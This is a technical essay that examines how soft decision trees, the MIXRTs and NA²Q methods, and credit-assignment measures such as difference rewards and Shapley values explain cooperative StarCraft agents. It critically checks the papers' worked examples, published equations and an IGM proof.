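A decision tree reaches its answer through a short series of tests. For a Stalker, the tree might check whether the nearest Zealot is closer than three units, then whether the Stalker's health is below half, and end at "retreat", and anyone can retrace those steps. MIXRTs uses trees in the mixer and to calculate the individual action values, which NA²Q calculates with a recurrent network. Its trees differ from the Stalker's in several ways, each of which affects how easily people can read them.

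### From hard questions to soft ones

The Stalker's tree is a hard decision tree. Each inner node compares one input with a threshold and sends the case left or right, and each leaf holds an answer. Gradient descent cannot train such a tree because a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the answer. Moving the threshold from 3 to 3.01 changes nothing for almost every case, so the gradient is zero, while the answer jumps for a Zealot at 3.005.

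The usual algorithms for hard trees avoid gradients by choosing one split at a time from a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the data change as the agent improves. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* that some earlier researchers rebuilt the tree from scratch to keep up with these changes, which was inefficient and might never converge.

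A soft decision tree sends every case both ways, in proportions that it learns. The node multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and passes the resulting score through a sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of going left and $1 - p$ the probability of going right. A small change in a weight now causes a small change in the output, so gradient descent works.

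Suárez and Lutsko trained soft decision trees in 1999. In 2012, İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın added a way to grow them in *Soft Decision Trees*. *Regularizing Soft Decision Trees* describes the procedure, which starts by fitting a constant and then keeps replacing leaves with small subtrees for as long as the fit improves. On ten data sets, İrsoy and colleagues found their soft trees significantly more accurate than hard trees, with fewer nodes. A soft node weighs all the inputs together, so it can draw a slanted boundary where a hard tree needs a staircase of separate splits.

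Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, chose the tree's depth in advance instead of growing the tree. They trained all the nodes at once by gradient descent, as MIXRTs does.

### Adding up the leaves

In this example, a soft tree has two levels of nodes and two inputs: the distance $d$ to the nearest enemy and the agent's own health $g$, both scaled between 0 and 1. Currently, $d = 0.5$ and $g = 0.8$.

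| Node | Score | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| Root | $-4d + 5g - 1 = 1$ | 0.731 |
| Left child | $3d - 2 = -0.5$ | 0.378 |
| Right child | $5g - 2 = 2$ | 0.881 |

The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. From left to right, the four leaves get

$$0.731 \times 0.378 = 0.276, \qquad 0.731 \times 0.622 = 0.455,$$
$$0.269 \times 0.881 = 0.237, \qquad 0.269 \times 0.119 = 0.032,$$

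which add up to 1. As Alpaydın and colleagues describe in *Bagging soft decision trees* (2016), every input travels down all the paths, and every leaf contributes to the output in proportion to its probability.

Frosst and Hinton took each answer from the most probable leaf alone, so the explanation is the list of nodes on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all the leaves made their trees slightly more accurate but brought every node into the explanation. In a tree of depth 8, that means 255 nodes instead of 8.

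The two methods can disagree about what to do. Suppose the four leaves hold the numbers 2, −1, 1 and −3, and that a positive output means "attack" and a negative one "retreat". The most probable leaf is the second, so the single-leaf answer is −1, retreat. The average is

$$0.276 \times 2 - 0.455 \times 1 + 0.237 \times 1 - 0.032 \times 3 = 0.238,$$

which means attack. Someone who followed the likeliest path through a tree that averages its leaves would get a clear explanation for the wrong action.

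Sharper nodes make this less likely. Frosst and Hinton multiply each node's score by a constant, the inverse temperature, to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. With a constant of 5, the second leaf in the example would have a probability of 0.92, and both methods would give "retreat". They also penalise nodes that send nearly all inputs to one side. Without the penalty, nodes tended to get stuck there, because the sigmoid is almost flat at its ends, which makes the gradient nearly vanish. The published equations for MIXRTs include neither the constant nor the penalty, although training can still sharpen a node by making its weights larger.

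Even with these aids, Frosst and Hinton's trees were less accurate than neural networks. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 classified at most 94.45% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.21% for a neural network. Using the network's predictions as extra training targets raised the tree's accuracy to 96.76%.

### Trees that learn by trial and error

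Silva and colleagues used soft trees in single-agent reinforcement learning. They trained the trees with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating the actions' values. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, following wildfires with two drones and hunting Zerglings in a StarCraft II mini-game. In the last two, each drone or unit ran its own copy of the same agent.

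After training, the researchers converted the soft trees into hard ones. At each node, they kept only the input with the largest weight and replaced the sigmoid with a yes-or-no threshold. At each leaf, they kept only one action. A person can follow the resulting tree by hand. The table gives the average reward of the best agents the researchers found.

| Task | Soft tree | The same tree made hard | Neural network |
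|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 |
| StarCraft mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The soft trees matched or beat the neural networks in every task. Silva and colleagues say the hard trees also remained competitive with the best networks in both the cart-pole and lunar-lander tasks, but this is hard to accept for the lander, where the average reward fell from 97.9 with the soft tree to −88 with the hard tree, while the network scored 87.7. The hard tree still beat an ordinary decision tree fitted to recorded play, which scored −280.9.

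Hardening can discard an input that a decision depends on. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a rule for the cart-pole task from a public leaderboard, which is to push right whenever $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$, where $\theta$ is the pole's tilt to the right and $\dot\theta$ is the speed at which the tilt is growing. A single soft node can represent this rule, but hardening keeps only the tilt, which has the larger weight. If the pole leans right by 0.1 but is swinging back at 0.5, the full rule gives −0.2 and pushes left, while the hardened rule pushes right. The published formula may also discard the wrong input, because it selects the largest weight without taking absolute values. For example, it keeps a weight of 0.2 over one of −3.

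Ding and colleagues hardened their soft trees in the same way, but got far worse results on the cart pole task. They had trained the trees to imitate a rule-based player. Before hardening, a tree of depth 3 chose the player's action 94.5% of the time and earned the full reward of 500. Afterwards it chose the player's action 50.0% of the time, no better than picking randomly between the two actions, and earned 42.5. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because Silva and colleagues trained their trees by reinforcement learning and reported their best agents. But the gap between their 499.5 and Ding and colleagues' 42.5 on the same task makes it risky to assume that a hardened tree will behave like the soft original.

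Ding and colleagues keep combinations such as $3\theta + \dot\theta$ by using two trees in a row, which they call a cascading decision tree. The leaves of the first tree calculate new features, each a weighted sum of the original inputs. The second tree makes its decisions from those features, so a useful combination needs to be learned only once and several nodes can share it. When they trained this model on the cart pole with reinforcement learning, its features gave most weight to the pole's tilt and the speed of that tilt, and its decisions came close to the known rule.

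Cascading trees can also be smaller than plain soft trees. On the lunar lander, a cascading tree that combined a two-level tree with a three-level tree had 144 parameters and imitated the player 88.3% of the time. A plain soft tree of depth 5 had 407 parameters and reached 87.6%. Ding and colleagues' conclusion that their design is more accurate both before and after hardening holds on the cart pole, where one small cascading tree still earned a reward of 497.8 after hardening. But on the lunar lander, hardening reduced the 144-parameter tree's accuracy to 35.9%, below the hardened plain tree's 51.6%.

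Training a hard tree from the start avoids the hardening step. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) improves hard trees step by step by applying the splitting methods used for ordinary regression trees to a differentiable loss. In 4 of its 17 environments, one of the decision tree methods beat the neural networks.

MIXRTs instead keeps its trees soft. This avoids any loss from hardening them, but a reader has to interpret nodes that weigh every input and leaves that all contribute to the output.

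Silva and colleagues also give a reason for caution in training soft trees by Q-learning, as MIXRTs does. They analyse four positions in a row, where the two middle positions give a reward and the episode stops at either end. The best policy is to go back and forth between the middle positions, which a one-node tree can represent with a threshold of 2.5. They fixed the leaves at suitable values and calculated where training would stop moving the threshold. Q-learning had five such points, only one of them at 2.5, while policy gradient had one, at about 2.47. This suggests that Q-learning can leave a node stuck at a poor threshold, but the tree in the analysis has a single adjustable number, and a model with hundreds of nodes may have other ways to reduce its error.

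### A tree with a memory

In the games of the StarCraft challenge, the current observation often isn't enough. A Zealot that has just gone out of sight is still dangerous. The recurrent tree cell of MIXRTs therefore gives each node a memory of earlier steps. In the MIXRTs paper, Liu and colleagues define the probability of going left at node $j$ as

$$p^j = \sigma\big(w_o^j\, o_i^t + w_h^j\, h_i^{t-1} + b^j\big)$$

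where $o_i^t$ is agent $i$'s observation at step $t$ and $h_i^{t-1}$ is the memory from the step before. The agent's previous action is also an input. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the leaf probabilities $P^l$, as before. Each leaf holds one learned number $\theta^l$, and the tree's output is their average:

$$h_i^t = \sum_l \theta^l P^l, \qquad Q_i(\tau_i, \cdot) = w_q\, h_i^t$$

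The model keeps the single number $h_i^t$ as its memory for the next step and also multiplies it by $w_q$, a list with one learned weight per action, to get the value of each action.

Suppose the two-level tree's memory is zero at the start of a battle. Its output is then 0.238. Let $w_q$ be 3 for attacking, −2 for retreating and 2 for stopping. The action values are 0.713, −0.475 and 0.475, so the agent attacks. Now suppose the left child also has a weight of −4 on the memory. If the next observation is the same, the memory, now 0.238, lowers the left child's score from −0.5 to −1.45. The output becomes −0.174 and the action values become −0.522, 0.348 and −0.348, so the agent retreats.

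An explanation that lists only the weights on the observation would miss the cause. To trace the cause fully, a reader has to work out why the memory was 0.238 by examining the previous step's tree and, later in a battle, the tree from the step before that. The memory is easier to inspect than that of a gated recurrent unit because each number in it is an average of a few learned constants, but the numbers still have no labels such as "Zealot nearby on the left".

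All the agents share one set of trees, so a reader has one set of weights to study for the whole team. The root receives the observation and a code for the agent's identity, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in that agent's position. The code adds a different constant to the root's score for each agent, which shifts that node's threshold. Liu and colleagues expect sharing the trees to speed up learning and help prevent lazy agents.

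### Why one tree is not enough

The agent with the two-level tree never stops. If the output $h$ is positive, attacking has the highest value because its weight of 3 is the largest. If $h$ is negative, the order reverses and retreating has the highest value. Stopping has a weight of 2, so its value is always between the other two.

The same holds for every tree that follows the published equation, however many nodes it has. The tree multiplies a fixed list of action weights by one number, so the best action is the one with the largest weight if that number is positive and the one with the smallest weight if it is negative. If the number is exactly zero, all the actions are equal. A StarCraft unit has between 7 and 70 actions, so a single recurrent tree cell could never rank most of them first. The original soft tree doesn't have this limit because each of its leaves holds a separate number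 for every action. An implementation could also remove the limit from a recurrent tree cell by adding a separate constant to each action's value, but the published equation has no such constants.

Liu and colleagues' example of reading a tree fits this pattern. On a map with three Marines on each side, they pick a node whose largest weights are on an enemy's visibility, its relative position and a health value. High scores at this node lead to a leaf that favours attacking that enemy, and low scores lead to moving west.

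MIXRTs gets round the limit by adding trees together:

$$Q_i(\tau_i, \cdot) = w_{q,(1)}\, h_{i,(1)}^t + w_{q,(2)}\, h_{i,(2)}^t + \dots + w_{q,(H)}\, h_{i,(H)}^t$$

Liu and colleagues use $H = 32$ trees of depth 3. Two would already be enough to make stopping the best action. Suppose the second tree has weights of −2 for attacking, 3 for retreating and 2 for stopping. Alone, it can only retreat or attack. But when both trees output 1, the values are

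| Action | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Retreat | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | 4 |

and stopping wins, although neither tree ever puts it first. In principle, two trees can do this for any number of actions, if the pairs of weights lie on a circle and the two outputs can point in any direction.

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for the ensemble. They describe it as a form of bagging, in which several models learn from different random samples and their errors partly cancel out. In their tests, performance was unstable with few trees and better with 32 to 64. Averaging out errors may be part of the reason. Another is the limit on single trees, which makes the ensemble necessary for the model to work at all in most of these games. The equations also differ from ordinary bagging, because one loss trains all the trees on the same batches,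 together with the weights that combine them. The last layer of a neural network works the same way, with hidden units instead of trees.

Using more trees makes the model harder to read. A tree of depth 3 has 7 inner nodes and 8 leaves, so with 32 trees an agent's values depend on 224 inner nodes and 256 leaves. Following only the most likely path in each tree still leaves 96 nodes to read, each with a weight for every entry in the observation. Liu and colleagues argue that trees of depth 2 or 3 are simple enough for people to describe, and even to build by hand. That is reasonable for one tree, but in the ensemble the path through each tree explains only one of 32 numbers, and the agent's choice depends on their weighted total. Because the total is a sum, a reader can at least rank the trees by how much each one added to the chosen action's lead over the runner-up.

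### How the mixing trees set the credit weights

The mixer in MIXRTs has 16 more trees, also of depth 3 but without memory. They calculate a credit weight $W_i$ for each agent. A node in a mixing tree takes in that agent's individual value and the global state $s$:

$$p^j = \sigma\big(w_q^j\, Q_i + w_s^j\, s + b^j\big)$$

Each tree averages its leaves as before. A weighted sum of the 16 outputs gives the agent a score, and a softmax turns the agents' scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The joint action value is then

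$$Q_{tot} \approx \sum_i W_i\, Q_i(\tau_i, u_i)$$

This formula is much shorter than NA²Q's. It has no shape functions, pair terms or baseline, and each agent contributes exactly one term, $W_i Q_i$. For a team of ten agents, that leaves 10 terms to read instead of 55.

Because the weights add up to 1, $Q_{tot}$ is a weighted average of the individual values and cannot exceed the highest one. If the expected return for a team of two is 8, at least one agent must have an individual value of 8 or more, whereas in VDN each could have a value of 4. An individual value in MIXRTs is therefore on the scale of the whole team's return, and it can be a share of that return only after it is multiplied by its weight.

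The weights also depend on the individual values, which makes the mixer more flexible than it appears from its formula. For example, no plain sum can fit all four rewards in the game that pays 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B, but MIXRTs can fit them exactly. Each agent can have a value of 0 for A and 8 for B. The weighted average is then 0 when both choose A and 8 when both choose B, whatever the weights. When they differ, the total is 1 if the agent with the value of 8 has a weight of 1/8. The mixing trees can produce this weight by giving a value of 8 a score 1.95 lower than a value of 0.

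In that solution, however, the agent that chose A has a weight of 0.875 and contributes nothing, while the agent that chose B has a weight of 0.125 and contributes the entire 1. Liu and colleagues write that an agent with a larger weight generally contributes more to the team, but here the agent with the smaller weight contributes more.

### The gap in the IGM proof

Each agent in MIXRTs acts alone on its own highest value, so the method needs IGM. Liu and colleagues state as a theorem that it holds. Their proof notes that the softmax makes every $W_i$ positive and concludes that $Q_{tot}$ must rise with each $Q_i$. It then compares any joint action $\mathbf{u}$ with the joint action $\mathbf{u}^*$, in which every agent takes its own best action:

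$$W_1 Q_1(u_1) + \dots + W_n Q_n(u_n) \;\leq\; W_1 Q_1(u_1^*) + \dots + W_n Q_n(u_n^*)$$

The same weights appear on both sides, but the mixing trees take $Q_i$ as an input, so the weights change when an agent changes its action. The right-hand side is therefore not the model's value for $\mathbf{u}^*$. Using the same weights would be correct if they depended only on the state.

A small example breaks the theorem. Let there be two agents, and let the score that determines an agent's weight be

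$$-4\,\sigma\big(4(Q_i - 1)\big)$$

A mixing tree can produce this score with one effective node whose left leaf holds −4 and right leaf holds 0. Agent 2's value stays at 0, which gives it a score of −0.072. Agent 1 can choose between an action worth 0.5 and one worth 2.

| Agent 1's value | Agent 1's score | Agent 1's weight | $Q_{tot}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.477 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −3.928 | 0.021 | 0.04 |

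Raising agent 1's value from 0.5 to 2 lowers the joint value from about 0.20 to 0.04. Agent 1 will choose the action worth 2, but the joint value is higher for the action worth 0.5. All the weights stay positive, so positive weights do not guarantee IGM.

The derivative shows when this happens. If $g_i(Q_i)$ is agent $i$'s score at a given state, then

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} = W_i\Big[1 + g_i'(Q_i)\,\big(Q_i - Q_{tot}\big)\Big]$$

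The proof accounts for the 1 in the brackets. The other part, which comes from the change in the weights, can make the slope negative when an agent's value is above the team average and its score falls steeply, as in the example, or when its value is below average and its score rises steeply.

The latter can happen even if the mixer gives more weight to higher values. For example, if the sign of the score is changed to give $+4\,\sigma(4(Q_i - 1))$ and agent 2's value is 5, raising agent 1's value from 0 to 2 increases its weight from 0.019 to 0.482 and lowers the joint value from 4.90 to 3.55. The joint value falls because agent 1's value is still below agent 2's but now has much more weight in the average.

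The gap affects training as well as play, because the algorithm builds its training targets by searching each agent's own list for the best next action. If IGM fails, this search can return a joint action whose value is below the maximum, and the model then learns from a target that is too low.

Removing $Q_i$ from the inputs of the mixing trees would repair the proof, and the theorem would then hold. The weights would depend only on the state, though they could still differ between agents because the published formula gives each agent its own leaf numbers. But the mixer would then be a sum with fixed weights at any given state, so its best fit to the game with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 8 would be the same as VDN's. MIXRTs can fit this game because its weights depend on $Q_i$, but that dependence also breaks the proof.

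A trained model may still satisfy IGM in practice. The slope stays positive as long as the scores change slowly. If an agent's value is 2 away from the team average, a score that changes by less than 0.5 per unit of value keeps the slope positive. One can look for failures by taking a recorded step, replacing one agent's action with each alternative in turn, and recalculating the weights and $Q_{tot}$ each time. If the joint value peaks at a different action from the agent's own top choice, IGM has failed at that step.

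## What do the credits show in recorded games?

The NA²Q and MIXRTs papers both print credits beside pictures from games and explain what each agent was doing at the time. The credits come from the trained model, but the explanations were written by researchers who could see both the game and the credits, so they need checking separately. In the StarCraft battles, the NA²Q paper prints contributions, while the MIXRTs paper prints only credit weights, which have not yet been multiplied by the individual action values.

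### Two foragers and their pair

The NA²Q paper shows step 4 of a foraging game, where agents 1 and 2 have individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03 and the pair has a credit of 0.10. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the two agents have learned to cooperate to eat food.

Whether 0.10 is high depends on what it measures. The text calls these numbers credit assignments, but the caption of a similar figure for a whole episode calls them contributions. If they are contributions, the pair term adds twice as much to the joint value as the two single terms together. That fits the paper's account, although a pair's function can also be high because of one agent's value alone.

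If they are credit weights, the interpretation is weaker. All the weights add up to 1, so the remaining terms share 0.85. The paper's two foraging tasks have three and four agents. With three agents there are three remaining terms, averaging 0.283, and with four agents there are seven, averaging 0.121. The pair's 0.10 would be below either average.

### The Stalker that leads the enemy away

The map `3s_vs_5z`, which the Stalkers can win only by kiting, is a harder test of credit. In one frame, agent 2 is kiting and has a contribution of 1.089, higher than its teammates' contributions. Agents 1 and 3 are attacking a Zealot together, and their pair has a much higher contribution than the other two pairs. A person who knew the game would divide the credit in roughly the same way.

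Agent 2's 1.089 depends on $Q_2$, which estimates the reward for the rest of the battle, so it doesn't measure what the agent earned at that step. It is also only part of the joint value. The maximum total reward in StarCraft battles is about 20, and the baseline, which belongs to no agent, may account for much of the joint value. Calculating agent 2's share therefore requires the baseline as well as the contributions printed beside the frame.

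In another frame, agent 3 runs away from its teammates and has a lower contribution than they do. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agent 3 not contributing to the team. They describe its move as a suboptimal action from $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, the rule that makes agents act at random some of the time, so by definition agent 3's own network gave another action a higher value. Since $f_3$ never falls as $Q_3$ rises, and the credit weights don't depend on the current action, agent 3's own term could not have been higher for running away than for that other action. Its low contribution therefore partly restates the lower value its network gave the move. The design does not guarantee that agent 3's contribution will also be lower than its teammates', so that comparison is more informative.

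Liu and colleagues compare these frames with VDN and QMIX, whose individual values they find hard to relate to what the agents are doing. In the QMIX frame, the values are roughly equal. The comparison is fair for VDN, because each individual value is also that agent's contribution, but not for QMIX, whose mixer may give equal values very different weights. A fairer comparison would include those weights, which can be estimated by probing the mixer at the same step.

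### Curves from 320 battles

The shape function plots don't depend on which frame is chosen. Liu and colleagues trained ten models on `3s_vs_5z` from different random starting points and recorded 32 battles with each. For each agent, they plotted the average contribution against $Q_i$ and shaded the background to show how often each value occurred. The ten models' curves lie fairly close together.

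All the curves rise, as Liu and colleagues say they expected. The weights inside each function are non-negative, so an averaged curve could fall only if the credit weights were smaller at steps where $Q_i$ is high. The positions of the recorded values are more interesting. For agents 1 and 3, most are around 3, where the contribution is positive. Liu and colleagues infer that these agents spend more time attacking, but the plot doesn't show actions, so checking this would require the recordings.

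Most of agent 2's recorded values lie where its contribution is negative, which is surprising given that it had the highest contribution of the three agents in the earlier frame. Liu and colleagues suggest that agent 2 tends to die early because it does the kiting, so many of its values come from steps after its death. That is plausible, since dead agents' values are at the far left of the plots, where contributions are lowest. But it means that the contribution of 1.089 in that frame is not typical of agent 2 over a whole battle. A plot of only the steps when agent 2 was alive would show whether kiting usually comes with a high contribution.

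### From pairs to individuals

Liu and colleagues also follow the contributions through one whole battle on this map. Early on, agent 2 has a high contribution while it kites, and agents 1 and 3 have a higher contribution as a pair than either has alone. Later, the single-agent terms are higher than the pair terms, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the Zealots attacking the Stalkers separately. The pair terms that include agent 2 stay low after it dies.

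The change from pairs to individuals has another possible cause. As the enemies die, less reward remains to be won, so the individual values may fall even if the agents cooperate as well as before. In the earlier three-agent example of NA²Q, lowering agent 1's value eliminated its pair term with agent 3 but only halved its own term, with the credit weights unchanged. The contributions alone can't distinguish this effect from a change in tactics.

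For the same battle, Liu and colleagues plot the observation masks for health. The Zealots attack agents 2, 3 and 1 in that order, and the mask values for the agents' own health reach their peaks in the same order. The mask's training loss alone would not produce this, since it favours large entries and health is falling. The decoder must be using something else in the agent's history, perhaps the recent damage. The mask does not feed into the action values, though, so a peak does not show that the agent acted on its injury.

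Xu and colleagues describe a very similar battle on this map with their later model. Agent 2 again does the kiting, this time against four Zealots, and has the highest individual contribution, 1.337. Agents 1 and 3 are again the strongest pair. Agent 3 then draws two enemies away, and agents 1 and 2 kill the remaining targets. The contribution of agent 3 rises, and so does that of agents 1 and 2 as a pair. Finally, all three regroup and the credit becomes more even.

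Two different mixers give high credit to the same kind of behaviour, which is encouraging, although the values 1.089 and 1.337 are not comparable because the models divide the total differently. Xu and colleagues conclude that the match between behaviour and credit confirms that their model is interpretable, but the match depends on how they describe the behaviour. Agent 3 leaves its teammates in both papers. The NA²Q paper calls this escaping when the agent's contribution is low, while Xu and colleagues call it delaying the enemy when its contribution rises. The two moves may be different, since a useful lure needs Zealots to follow it. The comparison would be convincing only if someone counted the Zealots that followed before looking at the credits.

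### Three Zealots with different weights

On the map `2s3z`, a MIXRTs team has two Stalkers and three Zealots, so an equal division would give each unit a weight of 0.2. Liu and colleagues report the three Zealots' weights at step 10. The Stalkers' weights in this table are calculated from those, since all five add up to 1.

| Unit | Weight | Difference from 0.2 | What it was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
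| Zealot 0 | 0.233 | +0.033 | Fighting |
| Zealot 2 | 0.226 | +0.026 | Fighting |
| Zealot 1 | 0.163 | −0.037 | Away from its teammates |
| Each Stalker, on average | 0.188 | −0.012 | Mostly shooting from behind the Zealots |

The order of the weights fits the picture, but the differences are modest. Zealot 1's weight is 70% of Zealot 0's and only 0.025 below the average Stalker's. In the 2022 preprint, Liu and colleagues wrote that Zealot 1 "does not contribute to the team". In the journal version, they changed this to "not significantly involved" and reported the same three weights. The later wording fits the weights better, but they still treat a weight as a contribution. If Zealot 1's individual value were more than 1.43 times Zealot 0's, Zealot 1 would contribute more to the joint value despite its lower weight.

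When Zealot 2 dies, its weight quickly drops to the lowest in the team and its teammates' weights rise. The rise need not reflect anything the teammates did, because the softmax makes the weights sum to one. By step 34, Zealots 0 and 1 are both killing enemies and have higher weights than the others.

Zealot 1 has the lowest weight of the three Zealots at step 10, when it is away from the fight, and one of the highest at step 34, when it is in the middle of it. This change is the best evidence in this example that the weights depend on the situation, because a fixed preference for one type of unit or one agent could not produce it. But Zealot 2 is also dead by step 34, so Zealot 1's weight might have risen somewhat even if it had stayed away.

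### A healer and eight Marines

On `MMM2`, the Medivac has the highest weight early in the battle. It heals other units, and when enemies attack it, it retreats while its teammates move forward to protect it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the weight correctly captures its important role. Healing brings no direct reward, so a high weight for the Medivac would be a good example of credit for indirect help.

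The weight could also be high simply because this agent is the Medivac. The published mixer has separate leaf numbers for each agent, so it can learn to favour the Medivac at the start of every battle, whether or not the Medivac is healing. The two Marauders also have higher weights than the Marines, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the greater damage they do, but unit type would explain this too. Comparing early steps when the Medivac heals with early steps when it doesn't would help separate the effect of unit type from the effect of healing.

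On `8m`, where eight Marines fight eight Marines, the weights are almost equal. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the Marines all playing a similar role. That reasonably describes the whole battle, but at any one step some Marines may be shooting while others are still out of range. The weights would also be nearly equal if the mixer had never learned to distinguish between the Marines. With weights of exactly 1/8, the joint value is the average of the individual values, which is VDN's sum divided by eight. Any difference between the Marines must then come from their individual values, which the weights don't show.

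### Pairs or features

Suppose two Stalkers attack a Zealot together. NA²Q has a term for that pair, so a reader can see whether the model assigns credit to the combination. MIXRTs has one weight for each agent, so two high weights would look the same whether the Stalkers were fighting the same enemy or different ones.

MIXRTs is more useful than NA²Q for understanding why an agent attacked. A reader can follow one of its 32 trees and see which parts of the observation have the largest weights at each node. Liu and colleagues also calculate the preferred actions at every level of the tree, so the reader can see how the preference for attacking develops on the way to the leaves. NA²Q uses a recurrent network for this decision.

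To track feature importance over time, Liu and colleagues average the weights at the lowest inner nodes, counting each node according to the probability of reaching it. On `8m`, the importance of an enemy's distance and relative position drops when that enemy dies. The weights are fixed after training, so the drop means the observation now leads to nodes where those features matter less. This makes sense in the game, but it makes less sense that a dead agent's health has negative importance, since a dead unit has only one available action and its health can't affect the choice.

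### Choosing the frames

Both papers call their pictures keyframes, but neither gives a rule for choosing them. If NA²Q's credits were random, the kiting agent would have the highest single contribution in one frame out of three, and the attacking pair would have the highest pair contribution in one out of three. Both would be true in one frame out of nine, or about 11 frames in a hundred-step battle with the same roles throughout, so someone looking for a good illustration could easily find one.

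The credits are surely not random. Plots of whole battles are better evidence than single frames, although those battles were also selected. A single frame can show that a pattern is possible, but not how often it happens. For example, the kiting frame shows that NA²Q can give an agent the highest contribution while others do the close fighting.

Observers could test this by labelling every step of many battles without seeing the credits. They would mark which agent was kiting, which pair was attacking the same enemy and which agents were out of the fight, then count how often the credits matched their labels. Neither paper reports such a count. The code for both methods is public, and Liu and colleagues offer the NA²Q results data on request, so other researchers could do it.

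## Do the credits measure what each agent contributed?

Judging a credit requires a separate standard for what the agent contributed, because two observers could agree that a Stalker was kiting and still disagree about how much it contributed to the win. Several such standards exist, and they produce different results even in tiny games.

In one such game, two agents stand at opposite ends of a heavy box. The team earns 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. In the earlier food game, by contrast, the team earns 1 if at least one of two agents eats.

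### Changing one agent's action

A difference reward compares the reward the team got with the reward it would have got if one agent had done something else:

$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, c_i))$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions, which stay the same, and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$. If both agents lift the box and the default is not lifting, each agent's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1, so the credits add up to 2 for a team reward of 1. If both agents eat in the food game, each agent's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0 because the other would have collected the food anyway, so the credits add up to 0 although the team earned 1.

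Difference rewards are therefore not shares of the team's reward, but they are still useful for training. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that any action that raises agent $i$'s difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action.

The default action is hard to choose, and the credits depend on it. If the default in the box game were lifting, both agents would get 0. A Stalker that leads Zealots away would get a different credit if the default were standing still than if it were joining the attack. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that removes the agent instead, which again gives different numbers. Each comparison also usually needs an extra simulator run for every agent.

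Foerster and colleagues avoid both problems in their method, COMA. It trains a network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each joint action. It then compares the action an agent took with the average over the actions that agent might have taken, weighted by how often it would choose each:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'_i} \pi_i(u'_i \mid \tau_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}_{-i}, u'_i))$$

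The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each of the agent's own actions. With ten agents and ten actions each, it needs ten outputs instead of ten billion.

If each agent in the box game lifts half the time, an agent that lifts alongside its teammate gets a credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both agents have learned to lift every time, the average is also 1, so each gets 1 − 1 = 0. A credit of zero makes sense for training, because an agent that already does the right thing has nothing to change. But it would be an odd measure of contribution, since a perfectly trained team would get no credit for its success.

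### Sharing out the total

The Shapley value does divide up the total. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in the team's value when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

$N$ is the whole team, $C$ is the group that joined before agent $i$, and $v(C)$ is what that group can earn. In the box game, the first agent to join adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each agent comes second in half the orders, so each gets 0.5.

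Shapley values always add up to the team's total, and an agent that never changes anything gets 0. But they are the same for two agents that need each other and two agents that duplicate each other's work. In the food game, whichever agent joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each again gets 0.5. The difference reward distinguishes these cases.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, built a Q-learning method on the Shapley value. A direct calculation for ten agents would need the values of 512 groups of teammates for each agent, with and without that agent. SHAQ doesn't measure what smaller groups could earn. It learns from the full team's reward, and Wang, Gu and colleagues assume that the rewards of smaller groups exist but are hidden. The method estimates the joint value as

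$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i \delta_i\, Q_i(\tau_i, u_i)$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ took its highest-valued action. Otherwise $\delta_i$ is a learned number, averaged over randomly sampled groups of teammates. When every agent takes its highest-valued action, SHAQ therefore computes the same plain sum as VDN.

Wang, Gu and colleagues derive a solution in which all agents get equal credit when they all act optimally, "regardless of their roles". They call this extremely fair, but Shapley values don't generally have this property. If a third agent in the box game only watches, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while equal credit gives each agent a third.

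The theory includes a correction $b_i$ that is meant to allow for agents that contribute nothing. An agent's value is $w_i Q - b_i$, where $Q$ is the team's value, every $w_i$ is positive, no $b_i$ is negative and $\sum_i b_i / w_i = 0$. Since no term in this sum can be negative, every $b_i$ must be 0. Each agent's value is then positive whenever the team's value is, so the onlooker has to get some credit. The theory also assumes that two groups together can earn at least the sum of what they would earn separately. The food game breaks this assumption, because each agent alone earns 1 and both together earn only 1.

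The experiments show credits beside selected frames, as the NA²Q and MIXRTs papers do. In a hunting game on a grid, two agents must capture a prey together to earn 10. Wang, Gu and colleagues report these credits:

| What the agents were doing | Credits |
|---|---|
| Capturing a prey together | 4.29 and 4.06 |
| Next to a prey but not capturing it | 3.29 and 3.12 |
| Far from any prey | 2.47 and 2.84 |

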